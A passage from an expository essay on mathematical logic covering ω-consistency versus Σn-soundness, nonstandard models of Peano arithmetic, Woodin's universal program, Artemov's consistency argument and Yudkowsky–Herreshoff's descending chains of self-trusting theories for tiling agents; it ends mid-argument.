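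We still need to show that T* has the same theorems as T plus the trust schema and the true Π2 sentences. T* includes every true Π2 sentence, because T proves each instance of such a sentence, since the instance is a true Σ1 sentence. T* also includes the trust schema for T. By explicit reflection, T proves "if m encodes a T proof of φ(n), then φ(n)" for each m and n, and T* adds the general statement. Conversely, if T proves every P(n), then "for every n, T proves P(n)" is a true Π2 sentence, and together with the trust schema it implies "for every n, P(n)".

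The enlarged theory does not apply the schema to itself, so Löb's theorem does not rule it out. S has no such extension, because S proves its own inconsistency.

### Refusing an induction axiom

Salehi's counterexamples showed that a theory can be Σm-sound for a large m and still be ω-inconsistent. A more natural example comes from denying an axiom of induction. For n of at least 1, let IΣn be PA with its induction axioms restricted to Σn formulas. This is weaker than IΣ(n+1), and the difference between them comes down to a single induction axiom, A:

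for every w, if B(0, w) holds, and B(x + 1, w) holds whenever B(x, w) does, then B(x, w) holds for every x

The theory IΣn + ¬A is consistent, since IΣn does not prove A, but it is ω-inconsistent. Let P(m) be the statement that, for every w, if the two conditions in A are met, then B(m, w) holds. Logic alone proves P(m) for each particular number m, by starting at 0 and taking m steps. But ¬A is equivalent to the statement that P(m) fails for some number m.

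All the same, every Π(n+3) sentence that IΣn + ¬A proves is true, because IΣn already proves it. The argument is another application of the second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose IΣn + ¬A proves a Π(n+3) sentence π but IΣn does not. Then the theory V = IΣn + ¬π is consistent. Since ¬A leads to π, V proves A, and so contains all of IΣ(n+1).
2. IΣ(n+1) proves the trust schema for IΣn restricted to Σ(n+2) formulas. This follows from a theorem of Leivant, which *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) cites, that links restricted induction with restricted trust schemas over a weak theory of arithmetic.
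3. The sentence ¬π has the form "some x has ρ(x)", where ρ is a Π(n+2) formula. Now reason inside V and take such an x. If V were inconsistent, IΣn would prove π, and therefore ¬ρ(x) for this x. That is a Σ(n+2) statement, so by the restricted trust schema ¬ρ(x) would hold, which contradicts the choice of x.
4. V therefore proves its own consistency, which a consistent theory of this kind cannot do.

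IΣ1 + ¬A is therefore Π4-sound, and hence Σ3-sound, but ω-inconsistent. PA + ¬ω-Con(PA) is ω-consistent but not Σ3-sound. So neither Σ3-soundness nor ω-consistency implies the other, and the grades between consistency and soundness split into two branches above Σ2-soundness. One branch goes through Σ3-soundness, Σ4-soundness and so on, and the other goes through ω-consistency.

Salehi shows that adding any single induction axiom to an ω-consistent theory leaves it ω-consistent. This follows from step 1 of the Kreisel proof, because denying an induction axiom always produces an ω-inconsistency. Every ω-consistent theory is therefore consistent with PA.

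### ω-inconsistent theories whose arithmetic is true

A sound theory in the language of arithmetic must be ω-consistent, since a property cannot hold of 0, 1, 2 and so on while some number lacks it. But if the theory has extra vocabulary and soundness requires only its arithmetical theorems to be true, it can be sound and ω-inconsistent.

Suppose we add a new constant c to PA, with the axioms "c is not 0", "c is not 1", "c is not 2" and so on. The resulting theory is ω-inconsistent, because it proves that some number equals c and also proves of each particular number that it does not equal c. But it has exactly the same arithmetical theorems as PA. Any one proof uses only finitely many of the new axioms, so replacing c throughout with a number larger than any those axioms mention turns it into a proof in PA. If the conclusion does not mention c, the replacement leaves it unchanged.

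ω-inconsistency is not always a defect. The theory of the real numbers proves that 0² is not 2, 1² is not 2, 2² is not 2 and so on, and also proves that some x has x² = 2. This is just as it should be, because x ranges over all the real numbers.

A less obvious case is FS, a theory of truth that Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published in 1987. It adds to PA a predicate, "is true", that applies to the code numbers of sentences, including sentences that contain the predicate itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) gives the axioms and rules of FS. The axioms make truth follow the structure of sentences. For example, the negation of A is true exactly when A is not true, and "for every x, A(x)" is true exactly when all of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are true. The two rules allow one to infer "A is true" from a theorem A, and A from a theorem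 "A is true". FS cannot have the axiom "A is true if and only if A" for every sentence A, because the diagonal lemma gives a liar sentence, equivalent to the statement that it is not true, and the axiom for that sentence leads to a contradiction.

Vann McGee proved in 1985 that theories of this kind are ω-inconsistent. Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, gives a short version of the proof. For any sentence γ, let γ₀ be γ itself, let γ₁ be "γ₀ is true", let γ₂ be "γ₁ is true", and so on. The diagonal lemma gives a γ that is provably equivalent to "for some n, γₙ is not true". Now reason in FS:

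1. Suppose that every γₙ is true. Then γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on are all true, so "γₙ is true" is true for every n. By the axiom for "every", the sentence "every γₙ is true" is itself true.
2. By the same supposition, γ₀ is true, and this is γ. FS proves that γ implies "not every γₙ is true", so by the first rule this implication is true. "Not every γₙ is true" is therefore true as well.
3. A sentence and its negation are now both true, which the axiom for negation forbids. So some γₙ is not true. This is equivalent to γ, so FS proves γ.
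4. Applying the first rule to γ gives the theorem "γ₀ is true". Applying it again gives "γ₁ is true", then "γ₂ is true", and so on for each n. But FS has also proved that some γₙ is not true.

Deriving the ω-inconsistency does not require the second rule. *A Friedman–Sheard-style Theory for Classical Realisability* (2025) also derives it from the axioms and the first rule alone.

Stern also shows that McGee's theorem follows from Löb's theorem if one allows the ω-rule, which infers "every number has P" from the infinitely many premises P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. With this rule, the property of γ that "γₙ is true for every n" satisfies the conditions that Löb's theorem places on a provability predicate. FS also proves that 0 = 1 lacks this property, so by Löb's theorem FS with the ω-rule proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. Stern describes McGee's result as a variant of the second incompleteness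 theorem.

Even so, the arithmetical theorems of FS are all true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. This can be shown using the finite stages of a process called revision. The ordinary numbers stay fixed throughout, and at stage 0 any set of sentences may count as the true ones. At each later stage, the true sentences are those that held at the stage before. The axioms of FS hold at every stage after the first, because the true sentences are then exactly those that hold in some one structure built on the ordinary numbers. If a sentence A holds from some stage on, then "A is true" holds from the next stage on, and the second rule is safe for a similar reason. A proof uses the rules only finitely many times, so every theorem of FS holds from some stage on. The numbers are the same at every stage, so a theorem that does not mention truth is true.

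Each of the sentences γ₀, γ₁, γ₂, … holds from some stage on, but there is no stage from which they all hold. FS is therefore reliable about numbers, but if the numbers are the ordinary ones, no fixed set of true sentences fits all its theorems.

The table compares the main examples, all of which are consistent. The last two have extra vocabulary, so for them the soundness columns cover only arithmetical theorems.

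| Theory | Does not prove its own inconsistency | Σ1-sound | Σ2-sound | Σ3-sound | ω-consistent | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| S = PA + ¬Con(PA) | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| W = PA + "PA proves ¬Con(PA)" | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| PA + ¬ω-Con(PA) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| IΣ1 + ¬A (the next induction axiom) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
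| PA + a constant c distinct from 0, 1, 2, ... | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| FS | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

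## Nonstandard numbers and events at nonstandard times

Extending PA with a constant c and the axioms "c is not 0", "c is not 1", "c is not 2" and so on gives a theory with the same arithmetical theorems. This theory is consistent, so by the completeness theorem it has a model, which is also a model of PA. In this model, c must stand for an element other than 0, 1, 2 and so on. Logicians call such a model nonstandard and its extra elements nonstandard numbers.

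This follows from the compactness theorem, which is that a set of first-order axioms has a model whenever each finite part of it does. (In first-order axioms, quantifiers range over individual numbers, not collections of numbers.) If the whole set had no model, it would be inconsistent, and a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the axioms, so that finite part would have no model either. Here, any finite part of the axioms is true of the ordinary numbers if c is chosen large enough.

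### The order of a nonstandard model

For each ordinary n, PA proves that every number is either one of 0, 1, ..., n or greater than n. So c is larger than every ordinary number. PA also proves that every number except 0 has a predecessor, so the model contains c − 1, c − 2, and so on, as well as c + 1, c + 2, and so on. None of these is ordinary, since otherwise c would be too. So c belongs to a block of numbers ordered like the integers, with no first or last member.

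There are other blocks, because c + c is larger than c + n for every ordinary n and so lies in a later block, while half of c (rounded down if necessary) lies in an earlier one. A third block lies halfway between any two. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, describes the resulting order as the ordinary numbers followed by a copy of the rational numbers in which a copy of the integers replaces each rational. Every countable nonstandard model of PA has this order. There are uncountably many such models, which differ in their addition and multiplication.

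There is no smallest nonstandard number, because c − 1 is nonstandard whenever c is. But PA proves by induction that if a formula holds of some number, it holds of a smallest one. So no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the nonstandard numbers, and none holds of exactly the ordinary ones. Therefore, if a formula holds of every ordinary number in a nonstandard model, it also holds of some nonstandard number. This is called the overspill principle.

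### Halting at a nonstandard step

Let p be a program that runs forever. The sentence "p halts" means that some number encodes a finished run of p. A finished run is a list of states that begins with the starting state and ends with a halting state, where each state follows from the one before by the program's rules. In some nonstandard models, a nonstandard number meets this definition. If its list has c steps, then "p halts at step c" is true in the model.

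The entries for steps 0, 1, 2 and so on are the actual states of p, because PA can calculate each of them. The list then continues past every ordinary step. There is a first step, c, at which p has halted, but p is still running at steps c − 1, c − 2 and so on, and there is no first nonstandard step. Someone who watches p from the start never reaches step c. The list doesn't match any actual run, because an actual run that finishes has an ordinary number of steps.

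Hamkins (2022), in *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory*, points out that it makes sense to speak of running a program inside a nonstandard model, because a formula of arithmetic describes the program's operation. In the comments on *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, one reader asks whether this formula is still about programs when applied to nonstandard numbers. Another replies that in a sense it isn't, and that this is the problem, because first-order logic cannot express "halts" in a way that excludes such cases.

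If PA proves that a program p never halts, then p halts in no model of PA. If p never halts but PA doesn't prove this, then PA plus "p halts" is consistent and so has a model, in which p halts at a nonstandard step c. This is why an attempt to prove in PA by induction that p runs forever fails. The induction needs the premise that whenever p is running at step t, it is still running at step t + 1, and in this model the premise is false when t is c − 1.

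Some nonstandard models, however, contain no false halting events. The compactness argument still works if we replace PA with the set of all true arithmetical sentences, and it then gives a nonstandard model in which exactly those sentences hold. In this model, a program that really runs forever is still running at every nonstandard step. For example, if the program counts up from zero by one at each step, its counter equals c at the nonstandard step c.

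### A nonstandard proof of 0 = 1

Let M be a model of S = PA + ¬Con(PA). M contains an element d that satisfies the formula "d encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1". No ordinary number satisfies this formula in M, so d is nonstandard, as Grobner (2026) notes in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*. The program that searches for a contradiction in PA halts in M when it reaches d.

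In M, d encodes a list of sentences, each of which is an axiom of PA or follows from earlier ones. At least one of these axioms has a nonstandard number of symbols. To see why, let PA_k be the set of PA's axioms with at most k symbols. By Mostowski's theorem, for each ordinary k, PA proves that PA_k is consistent, so M contains no proof of 0 = 1 from PA_k. The longest axiom in d must therefore be an induction axiom of nonstandard length, for a "formula" that nobody could write down.

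This explains why S can prove that some finite set of PA's axioms leads to a contradiction, even though it also proves that each finite set of them anyone could write down is consistent. In M, the contradictory set includes an axiom of nonstandard length. That axiom is not an actual sentence, so it does not have to be true in M, and 0 and 1 are still different numbers there.

### A program that can output any finite list

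The search program can behave unexpectedly in a nonstandard model only by halting. W. Hugh Woodin found a program e whose behaviour in these models varies far more. In reality e outputs nothing, but for any finite list of numbers, PA has a model in which e outputs exactly that list. Hamkins (2018) gives a simplified proof in *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm*.

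The program e works in stages. At stage n it searches for a list s and a proof, from PA_k for some k, that if e outputs s at stage n, then stage n is not its last successful stage. The number k must be smaller than at every earlier stage. When e finds such a proof, it outputs s and goes on to the next stage. The program can refer to its own code because of Kleene's recursion theorem, a counterpart of the diagonal lemma. Albert Visser compares e to an exile who may enter a country only with a proof that he will eventually move on.

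The proof of Woodin's theorem has four steps:

1. The numbers k get smaller from stage to stage, so only finitely many stages succeed. PA proves this.
2. In any model of PA, each successful stage uses a nonstandard k. If some stage used an ordinary k, the last successful stage would too. The model would then contain a proof from PA_k of a sentence that is false in the model. But a stronger form of Mostowski's theorem is that, for each ordinary k, PA proves the trust schema for PA_k, so the sentence would have to be true.
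3. The ordinary numbers are a model of PA and include no nonstandard k. So in reality no stage succeeds and e outputs nothing.
4. Now take a nonstandard model M in which e outputs some list, possibly empty, and let t be a longer list that begins with it. Let n be the first unsuccessful stage, and choose a nonstandard k below all the earlier ones. Since stage n fails, M contains no proof from PA_k that e does not complete t at stage n and then stop succeeding. So according to M, PA_k is consistent with the claim that e does exactly this. PA can carry out the proof of the completeness theorem, so inside M one can define a model N of PA_k in which the claim is true. As k is nonstandard, PA_k includes every actual axiom of PA, so N is a model of PA. It consists of M followed by larger numbers, and in N the program outputs exactly t.

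The construction for any particular list starts from a nonstandard model in which exactly the true sentences hold. In this model, e outputs nothing. Hamkins also shows that for any infinite sequence of ordinary numbers, even one that no program can compute, there is a model in which the output of e begins with the whole sequence. The complete output is finite in that model, but its length is a nonstandard number.

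So PA plus "e outputs 7 and nothing else" is consistent, and so is PA plus "e outputs 8 and nothing else". Two observers who reason in these theories disagree about what e will output, and both are wrong. But neither will ever see evidence against their prediction, because both theories allow the output to come later than any step the observers have reached.

An agent whose theory includes the true statement that PA is Σ1-sound can prove that e outputs nothing, because Hamkins proves that e outputs nothing in any model where that statement is true. Suppose that stage n were the last successful stage in such a model. The model would contain a PA proof that e does not output this list at stage n as its last successful stage. It would also contain a PA proof, read off from the computation, that e does output the list at stage n. PA would then prove in the model that stage n + 1 succeeds. That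 is a Σ1 sentence, and it is false in the model because stage n was the last to succeed, so PA would not be Σ1-sound there.

### Why PA's nonstandard models do no harm

Everything PA proves is true, even though it has these nonstandard models. By the completeness theorem, a theory proves exactly the sentences that hold in all of its models, so extra models can only reduce what it proves. The contradiction search halts in some models of PA, so PA can't prove that the search runs forever. PA can't prove that the search halts either, because the search runs forever in the ordinary numbers, which are also a model of PA.

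The models of S are the models of PA in which the search halts. The standard model, which consists of the ordinary numbers, is not among them, so S can prove that the search halts even though it never does. Every unsound theory of arithmetic lacks the standard model. Having nonstandard models does not make a theory unsound, since even the set of all true sentences of arithmetic has them.

Hamkins gives another example, in which e is built for an unsound theory. A version of e exists for any consistent theory that contains PA and has machine-recognisable axioms, and Hamkins notes that every such version outputs nothing in reality. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence σ that is equivalent to "the version of e for PA + σ has a successful stage". If PA + σ were inconsistent, this version would find the proof it needs. Then σ would be true, and a theory with only true axioms can't be inconsistent.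 So PA + σ is consistent, and its version of e outputs nothing, which makes σ false. In every model of PA + σ, the program succeeds at some stage, always at a nonstandard time.

If a sound theory proves that an agent will press a button, that statement is true in all the theory's models, including the standard one, so the agent presses the button on some ordinary day. The theory may also have models in which the first press comes on a nonstandard day, but these don't affect what actually happens.

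### Why no first-order axiom excludes nonstandard times

A designer can't protect an agent by adding a first-order axiom that all times are standard. Arithmetic has no formula for "standard", so the designer would have to add a new predicate, "is a standard time", and axioms to govern it. The compactness theorem applies to this enlarged language too. If the designer's first-order axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, they remain consistent after adding "c is a standard time", "c is not 0", "c is not 1" and so on. The new predicate therefore applies to nonstandard times in some models.

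We can define the ordinary numbers by referring to more than one model. Hamkins shows that an element k of a model of PA is ordinary exactly when the statement "PA_k is consistent" is true in every model of PA that extends the given one. But this definition uses a quantifier over models, which first-order arithmetic doesn't have.

### Second-order logic

In second-order logic, quantifiers can range over collections of numbers. Induction then becomes a single axiom: if a collection contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, it contains every number. The ordinary numbers form such a collection, so there can't be any other numbers. Richard Dedekind proved in the nineteenth century that any two models of the second-order axioms have the same structure. Button and Walsh (2015) stress in *Structure and Categoricity* that this theorem applies only to "full" models, in which the quantifiers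 range over every collection of the model's numbers.

An agent that acts on proofs can't take full advantage of this. Every true arithmetical sentence holds in all full models of the second-order axioms, but by the incompleteness theorems, no machine-checkable proof system proves all of these sentences and no false ones. Any such system also has other models, called Henkin models, in which "every collection" covers only some of the collections. If the collection of ordinary numbers is not among them, the induction axiom can hold even though the model contains nonstandard numbers.

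A designer who switches to second-order axioms can therefore still make the mistake that S makes. Let P be the second-order axioms together with a machine-checkable proof system. If P is consistent, then P plus the axiom "P is inconsistent" is also consistent, by the second incompleteness theorem. This extended theory has no full model, but an agent that reasons in it will never come across a contradiction. Second-order axioms do prove more than PA. One of Yudkowsky's examples is that a program computing Goodstein sequences (number sequences that grow enormously before they fall to 0) always halts.

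### The ω-rule

The ω-rule is more effective. It infers "every number has P" from P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. PA with the ω-rule proves every true arithmetical sentence, which one can show by induction on the number of quantifiers. So a theory of arithmetic that contains PA and uses the ω-rule is either sound or inconsistent, because any false theorem would contradict a true one. For example, S proves every instance of Con(PA), so with the ω-rule it also proves Con(PA), which contradicts its extra axiom.

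Each use of the rule has infinitely many premises, so no agent could write out or check such a proof. In 1959, Joseph Shoenfield proposed a restricted version that replaces the infinite list with a program that outputs a proof of P(n) for each n. Artemov notes that this version can still derive Con(PA). But to check a use of the restricted rule, an agent has to know that the program outputs a correct proof for every n. This is a Π2 claim, and no general method can decide such claims.

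The agent could insist on a proof that the program works. Suppose a theory T has a rule that allows the inference from "for every n, T proves P(n)" to "for every n, P(n)". If T contains PA and has machine-recognisable axioms, this rule makes it inconsistent. Let P(n) be "n does not encode a T proof of 0 = 1". If n does not encode such a proof, T proves this by calculation. If n does encode one, T proves everything, including P(n). This argument can be formalised in T, so T proves "for every n, T proves P(n)". The rule then gives Con(T), and by the second incompleteness theorem T is inconsistent. The rule is safe when applied to the theorems of a weaker sound theory such as PA, just as the trust schema for PA is safe.

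### Artemov's argument about Con(PA)

Artemov objects that Con(PA) also excludes nonstandard elements like d. This objection concerns the same gap between a general statement and its instances. In the newest version of *Provability of Consistency* (November 2026), Artemov supports it by comparing Con(PA) with the series of its instances. Adding the whole series to PA gives no new theorems, but adding Con(PA) does. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is strictly stronger than the consistency of PA, so PA's inability to prove Con(PA) does not show that PA cannot prove its own consistency.

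A selector proof, in Artemov's terminology, consists of a program that proves each sentence in the series and a proof in PA that the program works. Given a number that encodes a derivation, the program first finds a bound on the complexity of the sentences in the derivation. Arithmetic can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, and the program uses such a definition to prove, line by line, that every sentence in the derivation is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, the derivation does not end with it.

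An early version of the proposal drew criticism on a mailing list. Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, replied that logicians had long known how to prove weaker substitutes for Con(PA), and saw no new philosophical insight in this one. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, objected that, by the two-case argument above, even a weak theory proves "for every n, T proves that n does not encode a T proof of 0 = 1" when T is inconsistent. Artemov answered that this was a misunderstanding and that the real proposal was different.

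Requiring an explicit program doesn't remove Heck's difficulty, because Grobner constructs a program that follows the two cases. If its input encodes a contradiction, the program uses that contradiction to derive whatever it needs. Artemov excludes such programs by requiring a genuine mathematical proof of consistency, which PA then formalises. This requirement is informal, but Artemov fairly points out that the usual view needs an informal requirement too. PA proves its own consistency in Rosser's sense, and logicians dismiss this only because they judge that Rosser's formula does not express consistency.

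The claim that Con(PA) is strictly stronger is less convincing. Artemov (2025) shows in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* that PA proves Con(PA) is equivalent to a formal version of "every sentence in the series is true". So Con(PA) is stronger than the sentences taken one at a time, but no stronger than the claim that they are all true. An agent still needs Con(PA) to rely on this general claim.

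PA can also lack a selector proof of consistency for a true theory and have one for a false theory. As Gadsby (2025) reports in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), which is sound. But PA does have one for S. A simple calculation turns any contradiction in S into a contradiction in PA, so a selector for PA can be adapted to S.

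Artemov uses the selector proof to explain why we can rely on PA's Π1 theorems without assuming that PA has a standard model. A false Π1 theorem would lead to an actual PA proof of a contradiction, which the selector proof rules out. This argument also works for S, but it does not cover Σ1 theorems, such as the claims that the search will halt or that somebody will press a button.

### Tennenbaum's theorem

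One can also single out the ordinary numbers by requiring that a machine can calculate with them. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no countable nonstandard model of PA has computable addition or multiplication. Hermes and Kirst (2023), in *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*, give several versions of the proof and check them by computer. A common proof starts from the fact that no program can sort programs by halting on every input and answering "yes" for each program that halts with output 0 and "no" for each program that halts with output 1. Any such sorter would be wrong about a program that runs the sorter on its own code, then outputs 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no".

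For every ordinary n, some number y records the results of the first n programs after n steps. The i-th prime divides y if program i has halted with output 0, and does not divide y if it has halted with output 1. By overspill, a nonstandard model also has such a y for some nonstandard n, and this y correctly records the result of every program that really halts with output 0 or 1. If a machine could compute the model's addition, it could find the remainder when y is divided by any ordinary prime, and so separate the programs that output 0 from those that output 1. No machine can do this, so the addition is not computable.

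Tennenbaum's theorem depends on which notions a theory takes as basic. In *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, Pakhomov (2022) constructs a theory that has a computable nonstandard model and is equivalent to PA, in the sense that each theory's notions can be defined in the other. Pakhomov first rewrites PA as a theory of finite sets, then replaces membership with a three-place relation R, chosen so that x is a member of y exactly when R(x, y, z) holds for every z. A machine can decide R in the model, but to decide membership it would have to check infinitely many z.

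The same construction works for every consistent extension of the theory, provided a machine can recognise the extension's axioms. So S is also equivalent to a theory with a computable model, and in that model the search for a contradiction in PA halts. However, Pakhomov shows that no theory equivalent to the set of all true arithmetical sentences has a computable nonstandard model.

There is also a more basic objection to using computability to pick out the ordinary numbers. A function is computable if some program calculates each of its values in finitely many steps, so anyone who doubts that "finite" has a definite meaning will also doubt that "computable" does.

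### Whether "standard" has a definite meaning

In *A Conversation about Nonstandard Models of Peano Arithmetic*, the mathematical physicist John Baez tells the logician Michael Weiss that "the" standard model may be much more nebulous than people suppose. Every sentence that PA leaves undecided is true in some models and false in others, and finding out whether it is true in the standard model may take a new mathematical insight each time. Baez adds that if the numbers we call standard included some nonstandard ones, then by overspill no formula could separate the nonstandard ones from the rest.

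Baez defines the standard model within set theory, as the model of PA that embeds in exactly one way in every other. But the usual axioms of set theory are also first-order, and in some of their models the numbers defined this way include nonstandard ones. Second-order logic has a similar problem. Button and Walsh describe Hilary Putnam's argument that we can't use Dedekind's theorem to explain how we pick out the ordinary numbers unless we have already explained how we pick out full models rather than Henkin models. That distinction relies on the idea of all collections of numbers, which is at least as abstract as the idea of a number.

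*Satisfaction is not absolute* (2013) proves that two models of set theory can have exactly the same numbers, with the same addition and multiplication, but differ on which arithmetical sentences are true of those numbers. The paper concludes that a definite number structure does not by itself guarantee definite arithmetical truth. The models can differ only on "sentences" of nonstandard length, because the structure of the numbers settles every sentence that somebody could write down.

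Weiss replies to Baez that our ignorance about the numbers doesn't show that there are several versions of them. Baez relies on the completeness theorem and the overspill principle. Both are theorems of set theory, but so is the uniqueness of the standard model, and it would be odd to accept the first two and doubt the third. Weiss adds that those who would rather treat mathematics as a game with symbols still need the ideas of a formula and a proof, which are hardly any clearer than the idea of a natural number.

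This second reply matters most for theories like S. S is consistent if no finite list of sentences is a proof of 0 = 1 in S, and it is wrong about the search program if no finite list of states is a finished run of that program. If "finite" is too vague for the statement about runs, it is also too vague for the statement about proofs. So a defender of S can't coherently rely on its consistency while dismissing its error about the program as a matter of interpretation.

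## An endless chain of theories, each trusting the next

An agent that reasons in PA plus the trust schema for PA can justify building a successor that reasons in PA, but that successor cannot justify another in the same way. A designer can add more levels by letting R0 be PA and each R(k+1) be PA plus the trust schema for Rk. All these theories are sound. An agent that reasons in R10 can build a successor that reasons in R9, and so on for ten generations, but the last agent has only PA.

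Infinitely many levels don't solve the problem. An agent that reasons in PA plus the trust schemas for R0, R1, R2 and so on can give its successor any Rk, however large k is, but it has to pick some k, and the levels count down from there. Logicians can continue the levels much further by numbering them with infinite ordinals, but every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so these lines of agents end too.

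Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for a chain with no lowest level. Their 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, calls agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. (More recently, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs.)

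### The unconditional version

In the simplest such chain, T0, T1, T2 and so on, each Tn is PA plus the trust schema for T(n+1). So for each formula φ(x), Tn has the axiom:

for every x, Prov_T(n+1)(φ(x)) → φ(x)

No theory here has an axiom about its own proofs, so it isn't obvious that Löb's theorem causes any trouble.

The definition looks circular, because T0 refers to T1, which refers to T2, and so on with no starting point. Stiennon explains in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* that the diagonal lemma can define all the proof predicates at once. The note, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released after a December 2013 workshop, also reports a theorem by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that the definition has only one solution. If PA proves that two computable lists of theories both fit the definition, then it also proves that corresponding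 theories in the two lists have the same theorems.

Every theory in this chain is inconsistent. T0 and T1 have axioms of the same form, except that the indices in T1 are one higher. Adding 1 to every index should therefore turn any T0 proof of 0 = 1 into a T1 proof of 0 = 1. T0 proves this, and also proves that if T1 proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since T0 proves that 0 is not 1, it proves that T0 has no proof of 0 = 1, which means it proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, T0 is therefore inconsistent.

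The list T1, T2, T3 and so on fits the same definition as the original list, since each of its members is PA plus the trust schema for the next. By the uniqueness theorem, PA proves that T0 and T1 have the same theorems, so T0 proves the trust schema for itself. Stiennon uses the theorem more directly, starting with a list in which every theory is PA plus 0 = 1. Such a theory proves everything, so adding the trust schema for it to PA adds every sentence as an axiom. This list therefore also fits the definition, and since only one list does, the chain consists of these inconsistent theories.

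One can also derive the inconsistency directly from Löb's theorem. Let I be the sentence "every theory in the chain proves 0 = 1", and reason in PA:

1. Suppose that PA proves I. Every Tn contains PA, so every Tn proves I.
2. In particular, Tn proves that T(n+1) proves 0 = 1.
3. By its trust schema, Tn therefore proves 0 = 1.
4. This holds for every n, so I is true.

So PA proves "if PA proves I, then I", and by Löb's theorem it proves I. Since PA is sound, every theory in the chain is inconsistent.

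### Putting a condition on the trust

Herreshoff found that a condition on each axiom makes the chain consistent. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. In the descending trust sequence, Tn is PA plus the following axiom for each formula φ(x):

ψ(n) → for every x, (Prov_T(n+1)(φ(x)) → φ(x))

If ZFC is consistent, every ψ(n) is true. Each is a Δ0 statement about a particular number, so PA can prove it by calculation. T0 therefore proves ψ(0), T1 proves ψ(1), and so on. Since each Tn proves its condition ψ(n), it also proves the whole trust schema for T(n+1).

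Each Tn has the same theorems as PA plus the trust schema for T(n+1), so the new list fits the old definition. This does not bring back the unconditional chain, because the uniqueness theorem applies only to lists that PA can prove fit the definition, and PA cannot prove this for every n at once.

The four-step argument fails for the same reason. At step 3, the axioms of Tn now give 0 = 1 only if Tn proves ψ(n). PA can prove that T5 proves ψ(5), and likewise for any other particular number. It can also prove the general statement that Tn proves ψ(n) whenever ψ(n) is true. But to complete step 3 for every n, PA would need to prove that ψ(n) is always true, which means proving that ZFC is consistent. Even ZFC cannot prove that, unless ZFC is inconsistent.

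### The first false line

To show that the chain is consistent, it isn't enough to show that one argument for its inconsistency fails. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's consistency proof uses a theory somewhat stronger than PA. Call it PT. It adds to PA a predicate "is true" for sentences of arithmetic, axioms that make truth follow the structure of sentences, and induction for formulas that contain the new predicate. PT proves that all the axioms of PA are true and that the rules of logic never lead from truths to a falsehood. The main argument takes place inside PT:

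1. Suppose that T0 proves 0 = 1. The last line of the proof is false, so the proof has a first false line.
2. All the lines before it are true, so it can't follow from them by logic. It isn't an axiom of PA either. So it must be one of T0's extra axioms, "ψ(0) → for every x, (Prov_T1(φ(x)) → φ(x))", for some formula φ(x).
3. A conditional is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. So ψ(0) is true, and for some number k, T1 proves φ(k) although φ(k) is false.
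4. T1 therefore has a proof whose last line is false. This proof has a first false line too, which by the same reasoning must be one of T1's extra axioms. So ψ(1) is true, and T2 proves something false.
5. By induction, ψ(n) is true for every n. So ZFC is consistent.

PT therefore proves "if T0 is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". If T0 were inconsistent, PT would prove that it is, because a T0 proof of 0 = 1 can be checked line by line. PT would then also prove that ZFC is consistent.

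PT is too weak to prove that ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves that PT is consistent, which is a Π1 statement, and if ZFC is consistent, its Π1 theorems are true. PT can carry out this reasoning, so if it proved that ZFC is consistent, it would also prove its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, PT would then be inconsistent. But PT is sound, because all its axioms hold for the ordinary numbers and ordinary arithmetical truth. So T0 is consistent.

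The later theories are consistent too. If T7 proved 0 = 1, T6 would prove that T7 proves 0 = 1, and so by its trust schema T6 would also prove 0 = 1. Repeating this argument would carry the contradiction back to T0.

Jacob Hilton found a shorter proof that works in ZFC. A comment on *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, a forum post about a similar chain, adapts it to truth predicates, and Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* adapts it to a different repair of the chain. For the descending trust sequence, Hilton's proof begins by assuming in ZFC that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n for which ψ(n) is false. PA refutes ψ(n) by calculation, so the extra axioms of Tn add nothing and Tn has the same theorems as PA, which is R0. T(n−1) therefore has the same theorems as R1, T(n−2) the same as R2, and so on back to T0, which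 has the same theorems as Rn. Since Rn is sound, T0 is consistent.

ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T0 is consistent". If T0 were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that it is, and hence that ZFC is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent, which implies that T0 is consistent, a contradiction. So T0 is consistent whether or not ZFC is. ZFC can formalise this reasoning, as the comment points out for its own chain, so it proves outright that T0 is consistent.

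### T0 proves that set theory is inconsistent

T0 does not return the compliment, because it proves that ZFC is inconsistent. One can see this by adapting the four-step argument against the unconditional chain. Let J be the sentence "every theory in the chain proves that ZFC is inconsistent", and reason in PA again:

1. Suppose that PA proves J. Then every Tn proves J, and in particular proves that T(n+1) proves that ZFC is inconsistent.
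2. One of the axioms of Tn turns this into "if ψ(n), then ZFC is inconsistent".
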